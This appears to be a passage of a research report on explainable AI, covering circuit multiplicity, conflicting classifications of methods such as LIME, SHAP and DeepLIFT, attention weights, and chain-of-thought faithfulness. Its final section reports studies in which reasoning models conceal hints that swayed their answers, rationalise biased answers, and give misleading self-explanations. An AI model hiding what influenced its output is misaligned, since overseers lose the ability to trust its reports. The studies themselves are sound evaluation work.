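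When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second, excluding networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the second search, and none had exactly one interpretation in the first. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that spare capacity causes part of the multiplicity. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as 0 or 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

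The interpretations disagree less than the largest figures suggest. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. Some label a unit "OR" where others label it "same as the first input", but the two labels differ only for a combination of values that never occurs in that network. Treating such labels as equivalent reduces the 24 to six.

The remaining six differ only in where the researcher sets the boundary between 0 and 1. One unit counts as NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) with the boundary at −0.003, but as NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) with the boundary at 0.321. Both labels can fit because the unit's activation has a different level depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are 1. A realist can say that the unit records how many inputs are 1, and that NAND and NOR are two rough descriptions of this. The descriptions conflict because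 the researcher allows each unit only two values.

This reply does not address the existence of many circuits, but a realist can respond that each one computes XOR when the rest of the network is deleted, while the intact network runs all its parts together. In the earlier patching example, restoring either of two activations recovered the output, but "the larger of the two" was still the only complete description. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test along these lines, in which an explanation must account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. They doubt that simplicity can single out one explanation, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

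They also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. An explanation that lets us predict and control the network's behaviour may be good enough, and physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. In any case, the realist's complete description is short for a network with six hidden units, but for a large model it would be too long for anyone to read. A readable explanation has to leave out most of the network, and people with different purposes will leave out different parts.

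### Alternative circuits in language models

Later studies looked for several circuits for the same task in language models, where nobody can list every circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 a standard test, which is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They trained a program to find a small set of connections that could do this alone, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing any of them. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. With either set alone, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The sets shared only 96 connections, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

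A set of connections that can perform a task alone does not necessarily perform it in the full model. Removing the first set leaves 1,193 of the second set's connections and most of the rest of GPT-2 in place. If the second set were an independent mechanism, the model should still choose the right name, but its accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Either the second set needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the model interferes. Chen and colleagues have shown that more than one small part of GPT-2 can perform the task, so neither part can be called "the" circuit, but they have not shown that GPT-2 normally performs the task in two separate ways.

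Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, kept the rest of the model running. He asked three small language models questions that need two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question he selected 12 neurons and copied in their activations from the first step, which often changed the answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the answer. Among the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third.

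Such alternatives were more common when the model had only a slight preference for the correct answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a strong one (4 of 13). This result is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the results. It is plausible, though, since many different small changes can alter a close decision. If it holds, the same model might have a unique explanation for some inputs but not for others.

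Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied words were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but connections found with words of one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words made no reliable difference. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

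This supports the realist, since the list of connections may vary while the computation they are part of stays the same. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, finds that the reply does not always work. He varied the settings of circuit-finding software instead of the words, and took every setting from a published implementation. He ran 15,840 combinations on GPT-2, using a task in which the model must choose the right name. About half produced a usable circuit. Half of all pairs of these circuits shared at most 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated, so they were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

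A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement of which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was, the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Pairs of setting combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to late layers. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, versus 38.2% for random circuits.

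Mahale studied one model and one task, and some of his settings measure different things, so part of the disagreement may come from asking different questions. Such differences would be harmless if analysts stated which question they were answering. But an analyst who files only "early layers" has not done so, and another using the same software and equally defensible settings could file "late layers" for the same model.

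## How published schemes classify the same method differently

Different surveys of explainable AI often put the same method in different classes. LIME, for example, is a surrogate model in one survey, an explanation by simplification in another and a measure of feature importance in a third. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose or discuss classification schemes. Speith considers the papers representative but does not claim to have selected them systematically. He found four ways of building categories in them.

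The functioning-based approach sorts methods by how they extract information from a model. Speith's example is Samek and Müller's (2019) scheme in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The scheme's classes are surrogates, local perturbations, methods that use the model's internal structure, and meta-explanations, which go beyond individual explanations to describe the model's behaviour. Speith drops surrogates from this list because a surrogate is the result of a procedure, and that procedure could be a perturbation.

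The result-based approach sorts methods by what they return. Speith's example is *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), whose categories he summarises as feature importance, surrogate models and examples.

Five papers describe each method on several separate dimensions, an approach Speith calls conceptual. The usual dimensions are stage (built-in or post hoc), applicability (any model or only certain kinds) and scope (local or global). Sokol and Flach list more than 30 dimensions. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, concentrate on whether an explanation is numerical, rule-based, textual, visual or mixed.

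The remaining four papers (Barredo Arrieta et al.; Minh et al.; Angelov et al.; Belle and Papantonis) mix these approaches. They first divide methods by stage and applicability, then list simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side.

Speith looked up seven well-known methods in five of the papers. A dash means that he records no classification.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
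|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogates | Mixed |
| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | – | Numerical |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbations | Visual |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Leveraging structure | Visual |
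| LRP | Pixel-based | – | – | Leveraging structure | Visual |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numerical |
| Counterfactuals | – | Local | Example-based | – | – |

Speith accepts that schemes with different purposes will differ somewhat, but he is concerned that newcomers cannot tell which differences matter. The table does not help them, because it shows changes in wording and changes in substance in the same way.

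### Different names, and one name with several meanings

Some of the conflicts are only verbal. "Surrogate model", "simplification" and "explaining with surrogates" all mean that LIME fits a simpler model. The surveys also agree about SHAP, because "feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance" are three names for one class. Speith objects to "simplification" because it could also mean altering the original model, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call architecture modification.

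Schemes also do the opposite and use one name for several classes, which is harder to notice. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) calls SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals "instance-based", meaning they explain a single output. The term is easy to confuse with McDermid and colleagues' "example-based", which covers counterfactuals but excludes SHAP and LIME.

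"Post hoc" has at least four meanings. As noted earlier, it ordinarily means "after training", but CNIL uses it only for methods that retrieve training examples. McDermid and colleagues classify explanations by whether they come before, at the same time as or after a prediction, and use "post-hoc" for those that a company might give an affected person afterwards. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, report that people often use the term for behavioural methods, which relate inputs to outputs, as opposed to mechanistic methods, which examine a model's internal workings. They also use it in the ordinary sense, since they describe their paper as mainly about post hoc methods and include circuit tracing, a mechanistic method.

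Suppose a hospital's software displays a saliency map next to each prediction. The map is post hoc in the ordinary and behavioural senses. It is not post hoc in CNIL's sense, because it retrieves no training images, or on McDermid and colleagues' timeline, because it appears at the same time as the prediction. A regulator who asked for "post hoc explanations" could therefore receive quite different things from four suppliers, each using the term with some precedent.

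### Labels that answer different questions

LRP has three labels in Speith's comparison, and all of them are correct. "Pixel-based" describes what the method scores, "leveraging structure" describes how it calculates the scores, and "visual" describes how it displays them. The labels would conflict only in a scheme that allowed just one of them.

In the mixed schemes, one method can belong to several classes. Suppose that LIME explains why a network labelled a photograph "dog". It fits a simpler model, scores the patches of the photograph, shows the scores as coloured regions, and explains a single prediction. Each of these facts puts it in a different one of the mixed approach's four classes. Speith points out that drawing the classes on one level suggests that they exclude each other, and that Minh and colleagues are unusual among the mixed papers in saying that some methods fit several.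 He still recommends the mixed approach to newcomers because it covers so many methods. This seems doubtful, since newcomers are the readers least likely to notice the overlap.

Belle and Papantonis classify counterfactuals as local. McDermid and colleagues classify them as example-based, but they divide local methods into feature-importance and example-based ones, so counterfactuals are local in their scheme too. Speith gives counterfactuals as one of his two main examples of conflict, writing that their classifications, like those of TCAV, "do not coincide in the slightest". The conflict appears only because his table lists the example-based class without the broader local class that contains it.

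The labels for TCAV are also compatible. "Concept model" describes what the method is about, and "meta-explanation" refers to its scope, which extends beyond single predictions. TCAV's score summarises many local results, one for each zebra image. But Speith defines a meta-explanation more narrowly, as one built from the explanations that other methods produce. SpRAy meets this definition because it clusters LRP heat maps to find patterns across a data set, but TCAV does not, because it works directly on the network's activations.

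### DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

The most puzzling conflict in the table is over whether DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients is perturbation-based. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller classify Integrated Gradients as perturbation-based, but not DeepLIFT.

| | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on other inputs | Yes, along a path from the baseline | Yes, on the reference |
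| Differentiates the output | Yes | No, it uses slopes between two points |
| Applies its own rule at each layer | No | Yes |

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both run the model on inputs other than the one being explained, so both could count as perturbation methods. If a scheme first separates out the methods that use derivatives, Integrated Gradients is classed as a gradient method and DeepLIFT remains among the perturbation methods. If it first separates out the methods with their own layer-by-layer rules, DeepLIFT is classed as a structural method and Integrated Gradients remains among the perturbation methods. Samek and Müller describe their perturbation class as testing the model's response to local changes, for example "by utilizing gradient information", which would explain why they include Integrated Gradients in it.

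On this reading, the two papers agree about how both methods work but disagree about which of a method's features should determine its class. A scheme that allowed two labels per method would put both under "perturbation" and give each a second label.

Speith's description of the classes makes the boundary between them less clear. He describes examining gradients as a popular way to use a network's structure, which would put Integrated Gradients in the same class as DeepLIFT. But his comparison correctly reports that Samek and Müller put the two methods in different classes.

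Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2025) present SHAP as a framework that covers seven earlier methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation, and also call SHAP perturbation-based. Together, these statements imply that relevance propagation is also perturbation-based, although it works by a backward pass. Lundberg and Lee's framework groups these methods by the form of their explanations, a sum with one term per feature, and methods that share this form can still calculate the terms differently.

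### Disagreements about what a method does

A few conflicts remain even when the terms are clear and a method may have several labels. For example, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) describes sensitivity analysis as altering the feature values of the input being explained, and cites the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues and the influence functions of Koh and Liang as instances. This description is loose but understandable for gradient maps, since a derivative predicts the effect of a tiny alteration. It is wrong for influence functions, which estimate the effect of changing a training example's weight and leave the input unchanged.

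The mixed schemes differ on whether a method that works only on certain kinds of model can give local or visual explanations. Barredo Arrieta et al. and Minh et al. say that it can, while Angelov et al. and Belle and Papantonis leave such explanations out of the branch for model-specific methods. Speith finds no basis for leaving them out, and a saliency map is a counterexample to the exclusion because it requires the network's derivatives, explains one image and is itself an image.

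Dhar and colleagues list SHAP among global methods in their text, but group it with LIME as a local surrogate in a table caption. SHAP values explain one prediction, and a user gets a global picture only by combining the values for many predictions. Both labels can be defended for different uses of SHAP, but the paper does not specify which use each label refers to.

The schemes differ most on counterfactuals. When Speith applies his own scheme, he moves them to feature relevance, because they show which inputs would have to change. McDermid and colleagues treat them as examples. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, put them in a separate class with other contrastive explanations.

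Ben's loan application shows why the classification of counterfactuals matters. His income of 0.3 and savings of 0.2 gave him a score of 0.5, and he needed 0.8. Setting his income to zero would lower his score by 0.3, and setting his savings to zero would lower it by 0.2, so both mattered, income more than savings. A counterfactual that raises his savings to 0.5 leaves his income unchanged, so if read as a statement of relevance, it suggests that income did not matter. Another counterfactual, which raises his income to 0.6, would suggest that savings did not matter. Each counterfactual shows one change that would be enough for approval and does not rank the features. Classifying counterfactuals as examples, or in a class of their own, avoids this misreading.

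### Three-part schemes and what they leave out

CNIL's questions concern calculation, object and criterion. Several other schemes also have three parts, but the parts are different.

Of the distinctions Speith found in the eleven papers, only stage, applicability and scope appear in most of them. Knowing all three does not answer any of CNIL's questions. Applicability concerns access to the model, which limits the calculations a method could use but does not identify which one it uses. Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP and a black-box search for counterfactuals are all post hoc, model-agnostic and local. This scheme therefore classifies occlusion and Shapley values the same way, although they gave different results for the product model discussed earlier.

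Schwalbe and Finzel analysed more than 70 surveys, merged synonymous terms and arranged the result in the order someone might follow to build an explanation system. Their top level consists of the problem, the "explanator" that produces the explanation, and the metrics for judging it. They classify the object of explanation in more detail than CNIL does. A method may explain the model's processing, its inner representations (subdivided into units, vectors and layers), its development during training, its uncertainty or the data.

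Schwalbe and Finzel's metrics address the criterion of correctness. Some, such as faithfulness and stability, require no people. Others test how well people understand an explanation, and the rest measure its effects in actual use. The consistency metric requires networks that compute the same function to receive the same explanation, and DeepLIFT failed it for the networks p and q. Schwalbe and Finzel note that this requirement suits model-agnostic methods, but that when a method examines a particular network, it may be desirable for the explanation to depend on the network's architecture. Whether a failure counts against a method therefore depends on the object the method is meant to explain.

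Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme has no category for the kind of calculation, though it records whether a method needs access to the model's internals and mentions the number of runs as a possible constraint. They code more than 50 methods on the seven criteria they consider most significant in the literature. Seven of the methods, including LRP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, receive identical entries: they explain classifiers, need access to the model, apply after training, and give local, visual explanations of its processing in the form of feature importance. Yet one of these seven methods, by Fong and Vedaldi, searches for a small mask that changes the output, and another, Integrated Hessians, scores interactions between features instead of single features. None of the seven criteria is a metric, so the coding also does not record what makes any of these explanations correct.

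*Beyond Technocratic XAI* covers who needs an explanation, what needs explaining, and how to deliver it. "Who" includes developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and the people affected by a decision. Under "what", Dhar and colleagues classify methods by scope, by whether they examine behaviour or mechanisms, and by the access and resources they need. "How" refers to the explanation's format, which can be numerical, visual, textual or interactive, and not to how it is calculated.

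The distinction between behaviour and mechanisms partly identifies the object of an explanation, although methods that score training examples do not clearly fit either category. The access and computation a method requires give some information about its calculation. For example, Dhar and colleagues note that LIME and Kernel SHAP often need hundreds of model runs, while gradient methods need less computation. They discuss faithfulness but do not classify methods by their criterion of correctness.

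| Scheme | Calculation | Object | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage, applicability, scope | Access only | Omitted | Omitted |
| Problem, explanator, metrics | Access and number of runs | Included | Included, but not coded for each method |
| Who, what, how | Access and cost | In part | Omitted |

CNIL's questions have gaps too, because none covers who will receive the explanation or in what format. CNIL's typology would give the same SHAP values the same position whether they were shown to an engineer as a table or to a doctor as a bar chart, while Dhar and colleagues would distinguish the two cases.

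### Seven methods on CNIL's three axes

The table below classifies Speith's seven methods on CNIL's axes. This classification was made for this report, and neither CNIL nor Speith has published one like it. The object column lists what each method reads, then what it returns. The criterion column lists the property each method's definition is meant to ensure, not every test its developers reported.

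| Method | Calculation | Object | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Search | Input-output function; a changed input | Fidelity to outputs |
| DeepLIFT | Redistribution | Weights and activations; feature scores | Axioms |
| Integrated Gradients | Differentiation | Input-output function; feature scores | Axioms |
| LIME | Surrogate | Input-output function; feature scores | Fidelity to outputs |
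| LRP | Redistribution | Weights and activations; feature scores | Axioms |
| SHAP | Removal (and surrogate, for Kernel SHAP) | Input-output function; feature scores | Axioms |
| TCAV | Fitting a classifier, then differentiation | Activations; a concept score | Causal correspondence |

DeepLIFT and LRP are the only pair with the same calculation, object and criterion of correctness. Both pass shares of a quantity back through the layers, and both require those shares to add up to the total. They can still give different scores. For Ana's loan application, DeepLIFT divided the credit between income and savings, while LRP gave neither of them any. Integrated Gradients matched DeepLIFT there, although its calculation and object are different. These three categories are therefore not enough to predict a method's scores, and a finer coding would have to record at least the reference input.

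SHAP has two values on the calculation axis if the axis describes the procedure, but only one if it describes the quantity calculated. It may also have a second value on the criterion axis. Chen and colleagues recommend conditional Shapley values for learning about the data, so the criteria for that version could include agreement with the process that generated the data.

TCAV is harder to code. Its linear classifier does not imitate the model's outputs, so it is not a surrogate, and none of the six kinds of calculation listed earlier covers this step. The list needs either a seventh kind or a rule for coding each step separately. The criterion entry is also debatable. TCAV's derivatives predict the effect of moving the activations towards "striped", which is a causal claim about the network, but the method does not carry out that intervention.

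Speith's scheme puts both counterfactuals and TCAV under feature relevance, although they share no value in this coding. He notes that counterfactuals refer to the model's own input features while TCAV uses concepts that the user defines, and he suggests subclasses to separate them. Giving the two methods different object values would make those subclasses unnecessary.

Another person might make some of the coding decisions differently. If the object column recorded only what a method scores, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, LIME, LRP and SHAP would all have the value "input features". The object axis would then hardly separate Speith's methods, because he chose well-known methods and most of those score features.

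### Measuring agreement

Two schemes can be compared without translating their labels by checking, for every pair of methods that both cover, whether each scheme puts the pair in the same class. In Speith's table, Belle and Papantonis's scheme shares five methods with that of McDermid and colleagues: LIME, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals. Using only the main classes, the two schemes agree on seven of the ten possible pairs. The three disagreements all involve LIME, which McDermid and colleagues put with DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, while Belle and Papantonis put it in a separate class. Both schemes separate counterfactuals from the other four methods, so they agree on those pairs whatever they call the class.

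Some agreement would occur by chance. If we shuffled the five methods at random among classes of the same sizes, the two schemes would agree on 4.6 pairs on average. The adjusted Rand index, a standard measure, corrects for this:

(7 − 4.6) / (10 − 4.6) ≈ 0.44,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Five methods are too few for a reliable figure. Speith notes that Belle and Papantonis classify counterfactuals as local in their overviews but describe them in the section on simplification, where LIME belongs. If we follow the section instead of the overviews, the schemes agree on six pairs and the index falls to 0.23.

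This measures agreement between schemes, but a scheme is reliable only if two people who apply it separately reach the same classifications. Speith reports no test of that kind. Such a test would not be difficult. Two people would code the same methods on one axis, and Cohen's kappa would correct their agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the proportion of methods on which they agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. If they agreed on 30 of 40 methods and chance alone would produce agreement on 10, then κ would be (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.67.

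Even a single paper can classify one method in two ways, which suggests that agreement between independent coders might be modest. Besides the cases of counterfactuals and SHAP, Schwalbe and Finzel give TCAV as an example of a prototype in their text but code its output as feature importance in their table. They also call LIME a corner case, since it both scores features and approximates the model's decision boundary. Coders would probably differ on the same methods, and their disagreements would show which definitions need work.

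### Speith's three remedies

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy, a database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among the methods. The taxonomy keeps stage, applicability and scope, and adds functioning, result and output format as separate dimensions. A method can have several values on some dimensions, so LIME can be classified as producing both a surrogate model and feature scores. Separating the dimensions resolves the conflicts that arise from putting "local", "visual" and "simplification" on one level.

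Speith's taxonomy does not resolve the reversal of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, because its functioning dimension keeps "perturbations" and "structure leveraging" without a rule for methods that fit both. Allowing both labels would help, but Speith's description of gradients would still lead some coders to choose one label and others to choose the other. The taxonomy also has no dimension for what makes an explanation correct. Speith suggests that fidelity, the degree to which an explanation represents what happens in the model, could become one. Fidelity would be difficult to assign to a method in general, though, since LIME may fit one model closely and another badly. It is also only one possible criterion and can conflict with others, as in the suppressor example.

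Adding dimensions has a drawback, as Speith says of Sokol and Flach's list of more than 30. A reader who has to learn 30 definitions no longer has an overview. A database could handle that many, because users would search only the dimensions they needed. Coders would also have to classify methods one by one, and having two people enter each method independently would reveal disagreements. The database would need separate entries for versions of a method, such as DeepLIFT's two rules or the two kinds of Shapley value, since a single entry for "SHAP" would hide differences that affect the scores. Of the three remedies, the database seems the most likely to improve the classifications themselves, provided that it records who coded each entry and why.

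A decision tree avoids much of the dispute because the same method can appear at the end of several branches. Its first question might be whether a model already exists or has yet to be built. Speith imagines separate trees for high-stakes uses and for people from outside computer science. The quality of such a tree would still depend on correct information about the methods.

In a worked example, Dhar and colleagues recommend a method that their own classifications would rule out. A hospital has a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return within 30 days, and a clinician needs an explanation for one patient. The hospital can run only methods that need little computation. Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP, shown as a ranked bar chart, although the same paper lists SHAP among global methods and warns that Kernel SHAP can cause noticeable delays. SHAP may still be the right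 choice, since it does explain single predictions, and TreeSHAP is fast if the model consists of decision trees. But a reader who followed the recommendation without asking which version to use might install one that needs more computation than the hospital can provide.

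## Methods for language models that are hard to place

A language model returns text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and that text can include the model's own account of how it reached an answer. Researchers also explain language models with numbers the models compute anyway, or with a second network they train for the purpose. Each of these practices makes at least one of CNIL's three questions harder to answer.

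### Attention weights

An attention mechanism combines information from different words into a weighted average. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models in which an encoder turns each word t into a list of numbers hₜ, its hidden state. The mechanism then gives each word a weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. For a two-class task, the prediction is

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ),

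where θ is a list of learned parameters and σ turns the total into a probability. Colouring each word by its weight gives a heat map without any further calculation, and many researchers had presented such maps as explanations.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance, the gradient and the change in output when a word is left out. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With their main encoder, an LSTM that read the text in both directions, the average correlation with the gradient was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on hockey and baseball. With an encoder that processed each word separately, it rose to about 0.65 for both. This is probably because an LSTM's hidden state for one word can carry information from all the others, while the heat map colours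 only that word.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models and left the hidden states alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output almost the same, within 0.01 for classification. In one negative review, the model had given a high weight to "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the prediction remained 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so a map that highlights either is misleading.

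Different weights can give the same total. Suppose that θ · hₜ is 1, 3 and 2 for three words. Weights of (0, 0, 1) give a total of 2, all of it from the third word. Weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) also give 2, but none of it comes from the third word.

Alternative attention weights that leave the prediction unchanged are easy to find, because the prediction depends on a single weighted total, and with a long list of numbers many sets of weights can give the same total. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) raise this objection in *Attention is not not Explanation* and note that the average film review has 179 tokens. They also object that Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each text, although in the model a trained component computes them. A real alternative would be a whole model that predicts equally well but computes different weights.

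Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained such models, using the loss

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b).

The first term penalises predictions that differ from those of the original model b. The second rewards attention weights that differ from the original's, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. One model trained on film reviews had an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. The average divergence between the two models' attention weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. For this data set, Jain and Wallace's finding holds under the stricter test, although changing the weights moved predictions further from the original's than it had in the search on individual texts.

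Wiegreffe and Pinter also put fixed weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately, and trained the rest of that network. On film reviews, it reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial model's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter to the task that the adversarial weights mostly lack, although on a data set about anaemia the adversarial weights worked just as well. The test does not establish faithfulness, because a word can be useful for the task even if the original model did not rely on it.

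In a simpler check, Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a model to give every word the same weight. Its F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes diagnoses. Attention therefore hardly helps on the newsgroup posts, the data set with the lowest correlation, which affects how the earlier correlations should be interpreted. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded this data set from their later tests.

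The results may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied adversarial training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but did not obtain different weights. The failure of one procedure does not rule out that such weights exist. Current language models also have many attention heads in many layers, so there is no single set of weights to colour the words with.

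Both sides of the original debate about attention computed the weights in the same way, so the calculation axis cannot represent their disagreement. Jain and Wallace require a faithful explanation, and infer that the original weights don't provide one because very different weights can yield equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention may offer "an explanation" without offering the only one, and that the verdict depends on whether users want plausibility or faithfulness. Attention therefore needs two values on the criterion axis, depending on its use. The two sides also disagree, to a lesser extent, about the object, since Jain and Wallace examine the weights for one text while Wiegreffe and Pinter examine the component that computes them. The calculation axis needs a new value, perhaps called "readout", for methods that report a number the model has already computed.

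### Written reasoning and self-explanation

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. A model can also explain its answer afterwards. The chain of thought is part of the computation, because the model processes it while producing the answer, but a later explanation cannot have caused the answer. Both kinds of text may leave out something that influenced the answer or describe steps the model did not take.

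In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints that changed their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed the option was correct, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested option. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question produced 10,276 such switches, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

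Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to the number of parameters active per token. Models acknowledged the supposed earlier conversation 35.5% of the time, but acknowledged hints based on unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on how the acknowledgement is judged. Young's second procedure, which searched the reasoning for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, the first procedure gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. The keyword search accepts any mention of a professor's belief, while the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model writes, "The professor says B, but I'll work it out myself," and then reaches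 B by a weak argument, the search would count this as faithful, but the judge might not.

Young took the six kinds of hint from Yanda Chen and colleagues, who had found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. He suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they also know which hints and judge were used.

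It also matters whether the user sees the reasoning trace or only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and 0%. Final answers may omit the hint simply because they are short, although Young interprets the gap as suppression.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts with no planted cues. They gave 15 leading models of the time and one pretrained baseline 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors followed a general bias towards "yes"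 or "no" on questions of that type.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, with the explanation that the two are in different hemispheres. When the places were reversed, its output left out this argument, stated that "south of" has no practical meaning across continents, and again gave the answer "no". This happened in 126 of 200 attempts. The proportion of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini.

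Changing the order of the names might also change which facts a model recalls, and this could produce the same pattern without rationalisation. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because they detected some of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began. They say their test measures behavioural faithfulness, which is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate account of the internal computation.

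A third approach measures whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions and explain them, for example by predicting whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the proportion of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

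NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. But about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the sexes were swapped.

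These results are compatible with Young's, because an explanation can describe a model's general policy well enough to improve predictions but still omit a hint that changed one answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after test with both people and models, but treats it as a measure of usefulness rather than faithfulness. The same experimental design can therefore be classified at two different positions on the criterion axis.

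Written reasoning also needs a new value on the calculation axis, "generation", because the model produces the explanation as it produces any other text. The object is harder to specify. The text may refer to input features or general rules, but nobody can choose which activations the model draws on when it writes, so the entry for what the method reads should be "unknown".

A further axis would be useful here for what produces the explanation: the model itself, another model, or a procedure run by an investigator. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations by other models that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the outside model was stronger. The object axis could record this difference, since only the model itself has access to its activations, but it would not show that the explanation depends on the model under examination.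 The training that shapes a model's answers also shapes its explanations, so one fault can affect both, whereas LIME's regression procedure stays the same whichever model it examines.
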